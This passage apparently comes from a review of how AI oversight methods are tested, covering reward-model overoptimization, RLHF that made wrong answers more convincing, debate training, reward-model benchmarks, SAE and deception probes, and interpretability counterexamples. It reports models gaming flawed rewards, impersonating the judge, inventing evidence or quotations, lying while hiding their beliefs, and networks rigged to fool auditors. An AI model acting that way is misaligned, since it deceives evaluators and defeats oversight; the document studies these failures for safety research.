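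The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is itself a model. The gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 design, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, a proxy that learns to do the same will appear to be right. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The summarization study, which used human judgments, found the same rise and fall but had too few data points to establish a formula.

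*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It reports that the curve fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic one. As in the earlier work, the standard was a model's judgment, in this case GPT-4's preferences.

### Retraining the reward model

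Developers can try to avoid the fall by collecting new comparisons during training and updating the reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues did for games in 2017. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a score of 1.36. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

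*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The model in training writes the answers used to retrain the reward model. If it has already learned to write answers that the reward model overrates, retraining on them can reinforce the mistake. Gauthier and colleagues propose penalizing the model for the effect its answers will have on the next reward model, and report that this prevented the problem in simulations and in a language model with about a billion parameters. Their theory assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of large neural networks. It is not known how often retraining reinforces such mistakes in commercial systems.

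### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how over-training affects the people checking the answers. The study compared language models before and after RLHF on questions with known answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

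For the reading questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation between this substitute reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

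| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first case, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

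Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Most evaluators got worse individually, so the averages did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

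The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

The programming result is the least like ordinary RLHF, because rewarding success on two easy tests strongly encourages programs written to pass easy tests. The Chatbot Arena result is closest to practice. Both language models had about seven billion parameters, small even at the time, and three minutes is too short to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The experiment therefore shows what can happen when evaluators are hurried, as many people who rate chatbots are, and may not apply to experts who have a day for the task.

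Wen and colleagues also tried to detect their model's wrong programs with a probe, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger.

### Training a model to debate

Debate might help with answers like these because a critic gains by pointing out what the judge has missed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already trained debaters to argue about reading passages, assigning them the wrong answer half the time. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer and tested whether training against a critic would stop it from learning to fool the judge.

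The study used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the correct answers out of both the debate training and the baseline. The model in training was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

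In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward equal to the fraction of eight independent verdicts that accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so if six of the eight verdicts accepted a solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a third condition, the researchers trained the model on true correctness to estimate the best achievable result.

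| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True correctness | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true correctness, though this figure depends on a single run with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

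After the peak, the baseline solver's accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak because a developer without correct answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training the baseline.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. With TP and TN for correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN for wrong ones accepted and correct ones rejected, it equals

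(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Like the macro-F1 scores that Elasky and colleagues used, it gives a judge little credit for accepting nearly everything. The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

The baseline solver learned to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with debate did not learn to impersonate the judge or critic, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

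Slower training may account for part of the judge's stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in a given number of steps. Slower training is a weaker explanation for the higher peak. Accuracy and the balance between solver and critic also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, which suggests that training had largely settled and wasn't just slow.

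Other changes to the baseline did not help. The solver learned to fool the judge faster when the judge was asked to choose between two solutions. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

Skill at fooling the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With only 20% of the training problems, the model trained on true correctness did much worse on new problems, while the baseline's reward fell less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas a mathematical skill may apply to only a few. If so, a model could learn a widely useful way to fool the judge from a small number of exploitable problems.

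### Critics that fooled the judge

The good results came from critiques limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to trust lengthy arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably have the same result unless developers restrict the players. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

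The limit did not make critics honest either. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but by late training these critics rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved like those told to attack. The judge usually rejected their quibbles. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, critics invented quotations from the solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to its level with the standard judge.

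In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and criticize solutions before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In the longer version of the debate, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

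| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Harder, with room to improve | Easier, many already solvable |
| Length limit | Critiques of 50–150 words | 768 tokens per turn |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer than the baseline | Fell as critics improved |

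Kenton and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the problems. They think Wells and colleagues had to weaken their model, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, because it could already solve most of them. The length of the critiques seems at least as good an explanation. Wells and colleagues' critics could write several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues saw a similar failure when they set no limit on critique length. The two studies also used different judges, so neither isolates the cause.

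The solver was able to improve while the judge got worse because it only needs correct solutions to be accepted more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are nearly useless, but a correct solution is still more than three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for getting the answer right. If critics became equally persuasive against both, that reward would disappear.

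Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts, and found that adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver, because their preliminary runs with untrained critics did no better than the baseline. Choosing the best of many attempts can only find arguments that a model already produces fairly often, so it may miss tactics that emerge during real training.

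### What mathematics leaves untested

Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to see what went wrong. Debate is meant for tasks where no such answers exist. Kenton and colleagues hope to use it for "fuzzy" tasks, such as open-ended research and value judgments. On these tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in prover–estimator debate about long texts rather than mathematics, but they too chose tasks with checkable answers.

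Mathematics also tested only part of what debate is supposed to do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Even if the critic showed that one step was wrong, the answer might still be correct, and the judge might have to solve the problem again to find out. This removes much of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that a judge needs to check only one disputed step.

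A separate experiment suggests that a critic learns to identify correct solutions more easily than it learns to convince a judge. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for accuracy, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The slow progress is consistent with an earlier finding by Elasky and colleagues that, in debates without training, a better-informed critic helps only if the judge checks its claims.

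The gap between solver and judge was also modest. Both were Google models with similar designs and training data, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided. A person supervising a far more capable system might not be able to solve any of them. The experiment also did not include a model that had learned to deceive. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers, but the solvers soon learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers received more reward. Training might not remove a model's own lasting aim so easily.

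Finally, the researchers could adjust the rules while watching the true accuracy. Even without correct answers, developers could easily notice a critic that wins almost every debate, and a word limit is an obvious response. They would find it much harder to notice a critic that misled the judge on one problem in twenty, and a fuzzy task has no answer key that would reveal it.

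## Benchmarks with known answers: reward models, probes and sparse autoencoders

Testing a reward model or a judge by training against it requires a new training run for every test. A benchmark takes much less compute. Researchers collect cases with known answers, count how often the technique gets them right, and compare the result with that of the simplest alternative, such as guessing or an ordinary classifier. Anyone can then score a new system on the same cases. A benchmark can still mislead people if its answer key is wrong, or if a good score doesn't predict good performance in the use they have in mind.

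### Better and worse answers for reward models

RewardBench, released in March 2024, has 2,985 prompts in its four main sections, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the case right if the better one scores higher, so guessing would get 50%. Lambert and colleagues chose pairs with a checkable reason for the preference. One pair might contain working code and code with a bug, and another might contain a refusal of a dangerous request and a harmful reply to it. Some of the worse answers look polished but respond to a slightly different question. Others refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word.

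RewardBench came out 16 months after ChatGPT, and Lambert and colleagues called it the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Developers had tested their finished chatbots extensively, but they could learn little about the reward model from those tests, since a poor chatbot could also come from poor training settings. Several newer datasets for training reward models had no test set. RewardBench can fairly be called the first general benchmark, but Lambert and colleagues cite narrower work from 2023, including a set of contrasting instructions that exposed inconsistent rewards.

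RewardBench scored more than 80 reward models. The best, ArmoRM, got 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on the section with trick questions and closely matched answers. Three of the 20 best open models scored between 47 and 51 on that section, about the same as guessing.

### Do the scores predict the results of training?

A developer mainly wants to know which reward model will train the best chatbot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites attempts to find out whether benchmark scores predict this. Those attempts date from 2024, about seven years after Christiano and colleagues' paper. *RewardBench 2* also reports two checks of its own.

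The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In most sections, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Another section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and penalizes a reward model for strongly preferring red to green. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

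For the first check, a language model generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling.

The benchmark was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks beforehand. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse results. But among reward models that suited the model being trained, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well, raising the average to roughly 60. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had been built from a different base model. Malik and colleagues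 found the same pattern with other benchmarks and concluded that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a language model often writes three answers whose true quality is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 orders every pair correctly, and best-of-n sampling would pick the best answer. But reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely roughly in proportion to how far its reward is above average, so with such similar rewards the language model would barely change. A reward model that scored the answers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 would get one of the three pairs wrong, but the language model would improve much faster, at least at first.

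Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average variance of the rewards)^(−1/3),

where the variance is taken over answers that the language model is likely to write. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores, −0.51 with its accuracy on an existing set of answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and had built one of them to rank answers perfectly while giving them nearly the same score. Less accurate reward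 models also lost their advantage in longer training, as the true quality they produced levelled off sooner and could fall.

In another experiment, the best reward model differed between language models, so a single leaderboard cannot identify the best reward model for every developer.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They used two of these reward models, which had almost identical benchmark scores, to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B.

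| | Qwen3-14B as reward model | RRM-32B as reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choices with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Language model after training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so it did not reveal the collapse. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the choices between replies were based on. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A reward model might choose that reply because it has bullet points. A benchmark would count the choice as correct, but a language model trained with that reward model can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

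Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the performance of the language models trained with them, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The share of cases with both the right choice and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The contrast is probably exaggerated. Accuracy on HelpSteer3, for example, ranged only from about 73% to 76%, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Another reason is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged which reasons matched them, and some of the reward models had been trained to match such references.

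Lai and colleagues provided better evidence by changing the reward model's training. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter reward model for right reasons as well as right choices, the language model trained with it averaged 61.7 instead of 59.4. The gain was similar with a smaller reward model. This supports checking the reasons, although a reward model's written reason may not be what determined its choice.

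### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot directly check whether the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are correct. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether SAEs help with a task that has known answers. They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows from another. They then used probes to predict the answers from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model.

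An SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The team hoped that limiting the probe to a few meaningful features would make it harder for it to learn accidental patterns. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

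Their main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner choosing from several tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations, chose the best using validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the test AUC. Choosing the best result on the test data would have favored SAEs, because a larger set of methods is more likely to include one that scores well by chance.

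With plenty of data, the process selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions, but they found no meaningful average improvement when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer as rare as 5%. In two other conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe did no better when they flipped up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English prompts (AUC 0.99) but scored only 0.64 in French.

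Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After the researchers let those probes learn which tokens mattered, the share fell to 8.7%.

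In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead researchers recount that they wanted SAEs to do better, but promising results kept disappearing when they worked harder on the alternative.

One favorable result for SAEs came from a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature seemed not to match many of the labels, and a majority vote of three large language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. On the sentences judged mislabelled, the feature was much more accurate than logistic regression, probably because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels. Over the whole test set the two were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also be used to find mislabelled sentences. The lead researchers still found SAEs easier to use for this, since public tools already provided descriptions of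 the features.

### Google DeepMind's test and the dispute over it

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a task with a direct safety use, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) and new ways of making a harmful-looking prompt harmless, such as asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

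Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 SAE features could fit the training data, but they did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

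SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, which a probe could have used to tell them apart. Fixing this may have helped the ordinary probes outperform the SAE-based ones. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims for SAEs, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce probes that work better on new data. A reader of the *Takeaways* post made a related point about Kantamneni and colleagues' study, arguing that if a concept is made up of hundreds of simple features, a probe limited to 128 of them will perform poorly however good the SAE is, while an ordinary probe has no such limit.

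These objections are sound for the central claim, because an SAE's features could each have one meaning and still make poor probes. But the experiments rigorously test the claim that SAEs improve probing, and the results count against it. DeepMind's Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that a complete and crisp set of concepts should have done better on harmful intent, and that the size of the gap was a bad sign.

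Marks considered it fairer to test whether people can use their understanding of the features to remove a known shortcut. Marks and colleagues had done this, without needing examples labelled by gender, with a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well on that task too, which weakens the result in the same way as Kantamneni and colleagues' stronger probes did.

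### Probes that detect deception

Since ordinary probes did so well, they might also detect when a language model is deceiving someone. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on simple examples in which a model followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, or played a role. It then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, including deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

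The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence. One problem is false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The false alarm rate could be higher for honest responses that mention deception, because the 1% rate was measured on unrelated chat.

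Labelling the test examples correctly is a deeper problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to achieve something by creating a false belief. Chughtai had also worked on the probe study.

It is hard to tell whether a model's wrong answer is deceptive. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a reflex, whereas a model that deceives strategically would act differently if it believed the deception wouldn't work. Researchers can test for this by changing what the model believes about its audience, but each example takes careful work. Many test sets induce deception by giving the model a role to play, and it is unclear whether a model that follows such a script intends to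 mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

Some researchers instead try to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. This avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing what the model believes.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) labelled lies in three steps. The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for instance by making the model a spokesperson for a company with something to hide, and looked for contradictions. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with all the facts available and changed about 25% of the labels.

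Researchers trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie in the collection. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but was only 0.70–0.75 on the others. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize particular situations. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUC of 0.98–0.99 without this training when simply asked whether a lie had occurred. The Gemma detectors were fine-tuned language models, so their failure does not show that probes on activations would also fail.

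Cooney, Africa and Irving tested activation probes in *Did you lie?* (2026). They first examined models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found no good evidence that many of them believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new models that reasoned openly about a secret but denied it in their answers. Some used their knowledge of the user's gender and then claimed not to know it. To check that the models really held these beliefs, the team also gave them new tasks that required the beliefs without asking about them.

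When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the probes and a related detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest statements, so random guessing scores 0.5. The probes and the detector scored much lower on the models trained to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on models trained to lie |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.52 |
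| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |
| New probe, trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Language model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The older type of probe also failed when ordinary models kept the secret about gender because they were prompted to, so it seems unable to recognize that kind of lie. The new probe worked well in that case and failed only when models had been trained to keep the secret. Fine-tuning itself must have affected the signal the new probe relied on.

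The high score for reading the written reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. To label a statement as a lie in any such benchmark, researchers need evidence that the model believes the opposite. The benchmark therefore includes only lies that researchers could already detect, but detectors are most needed for models that hide their beliefs more successfully.

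## Proofs and constructed counterexamples

For many techniques, nobody has the cases with known answers that a benchmark needs, but a proof doesn't require them. If a method gives the same explanation for two networks that behave differently, nobody can tell from the explanation alone how either one behaves. One such pair refutes the claim that the method reveals how every network behaves. It doesn't show how often the method misleads people in practice, because ordinary training may rarely produce such pairs.

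### A circuit that changes the picture

In a paper first circulated in 2023, Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to their ordinary behaviour. They started with GoogLeNet and a unit, F, that responds to feathers. They wanted a new unit, A, that would respond to feathers in photographs but whose visualization would show a donut.

Their circuit has six units. D is an existing unit that responds to donuts. E is new, and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. B and C either pass on the activations of D and F or block them:

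B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Each letter stands for a unit's activation, and k is a number larger than D or F ever reaches. For example, with k = 100:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Synthetic image during the search | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A visualization starts as random noise and never looks like a photograph, so E stays at 0 throughout the search. The search can therefore raise A only by raising D, and it produces an image of a donut.

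"Six units" slightly understates the circuit's size, because E is itself a small network with six convolutional layers. E's task is easy, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. By copying the circuit for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, the team gave each class the visualization of a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team also replaced D with a stored picture to make one unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

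Another version needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added filters to ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activations reach that level. All 512 units in one layer then had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relied on visualizations. An auditor who knew about a particular trick could look for it, and in the six-unit circuit, units D and F still have their original visualizations. Most developers have no reason to tamper with their networks, and Geirhos and colleagues meant the circuit mainly as a proof of concept.

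### The paths through an ordinary network

The circuit works because photographs and visualizations take different paths through it. Geirhos and colleagues next checked whether the same thing happens in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They used visualizations of units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. At every earlier layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations from a class's visualization and those from photographs of the class. They rescaled the result so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

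The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were no more similar to a visualization of a cat than to photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The team sampled ten classes because it estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years of computing.

The result counts against the claim that visualizations show how a network processes photographs, though part of it could occur even if the claim were true. Photographs of airplanes share a sky as well as wings, and a visualization that isolated the wings would lack the sky. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as edges may differ, but argue that the middle and later layers should still respond alike to visualizations and photographs, because Olah and colleagues had described those layers as responding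 to parts of objects and complex concepts.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations scored low only because they look unlike anything in the training data. To check, the team tested photographs from a collection that has none of GoogLeNet's classes. Inside the network, photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled one another more than visualizations resembled ordinary photographs. This only partly answers the question, because two equally unfamiliar photographs may take similar unusual paths through the network.

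A visualization could also pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass while its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass.

### What the most activating image reveals

A better visualization method might pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues asked what any method of this type could guarantee. They assumed that the user knows the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and the unit's activation for each. The user then has to predict the unit's activation for another input. Guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error.

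A two-pixel image can show the problem. Suppose one unit's activation depends almost entirely on how bright the first pixel is, and another's almost entirely on how dark the second pixel is. Both are most active when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, so they have the same visualization. But when both pixels are bright, the first unit is near its maximum and the second is near its minimum.

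Knowing that a unit's activation can only rise as its inputs rise does not improve the guarantee. Knowing that it is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, might reduce the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, but no further. Exact prediction is always possible only for units whose activation never changes or follows a straight line in a single input. Limiting the image's overall magnitude, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, would distinguish the two units in the example, because the search would put nearly all of the permitted magnitude into the pixel that mattered. This kind of limit can help with simple weighted sums, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, but units deep inside a network are rarely that simple.

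The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with earlier experiments in which people who saw visualizations predicted a unit's response better than chance. The theorem rules out a guarantee that they will be right about the next unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce, but they leave open how often it does.

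They also tested the theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first few steps. People interpreted units better when the search turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). A second measure, based on the whole search, showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

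They advise using feature visualization for "exploratory but not for confirmatory use cases", and always alongside other methods. For instance, someone who sees wheels in a visualization might guess that the unit detects wheels, but would then have to test the guess on photographs with and without wheels.

### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Feature attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Saliency maps do this for pixels, and banks and hospitals also use attribution methods on tables of data, where a feature might be a person's income or age. SHAP, from 2017, is one of the most popular. It averages the effect of adding a feature to every possible subset of the others.

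*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's output for a blank input or its average output. It is linear if adding two models together adds their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users generally regard as strengths.

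When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the score. The table compares two such models, with a baseline of x = 0. Suppose x is the amount a customer has borrowed and the output is a credit rating.

| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Score at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| 0.5x⁴ − x | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.37 |

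A customer at x = 1 gets the same score from both models and would probably conclude that borrowing more lowers the rating. Borrowing more does lower the rating in the first model, but it raises the rating in the second. The score correctly compares x = 1 with x = 0, but doesn't show what happens when x changes slightly. The same problem arises when a model adds up a separate function for each of many features, because SHAP and integrated gradients then score each function this way.

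Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version for any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Roughly, the class has to contain models whose behaviour near the input can vary without changing the quantities that determine the scores. For some questions about a model's behaviour, relying on the scores may then be no better than guessing at random. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In the example, one run at x = 1.1 is enough to answer the question.

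### Whether real models are so awkward

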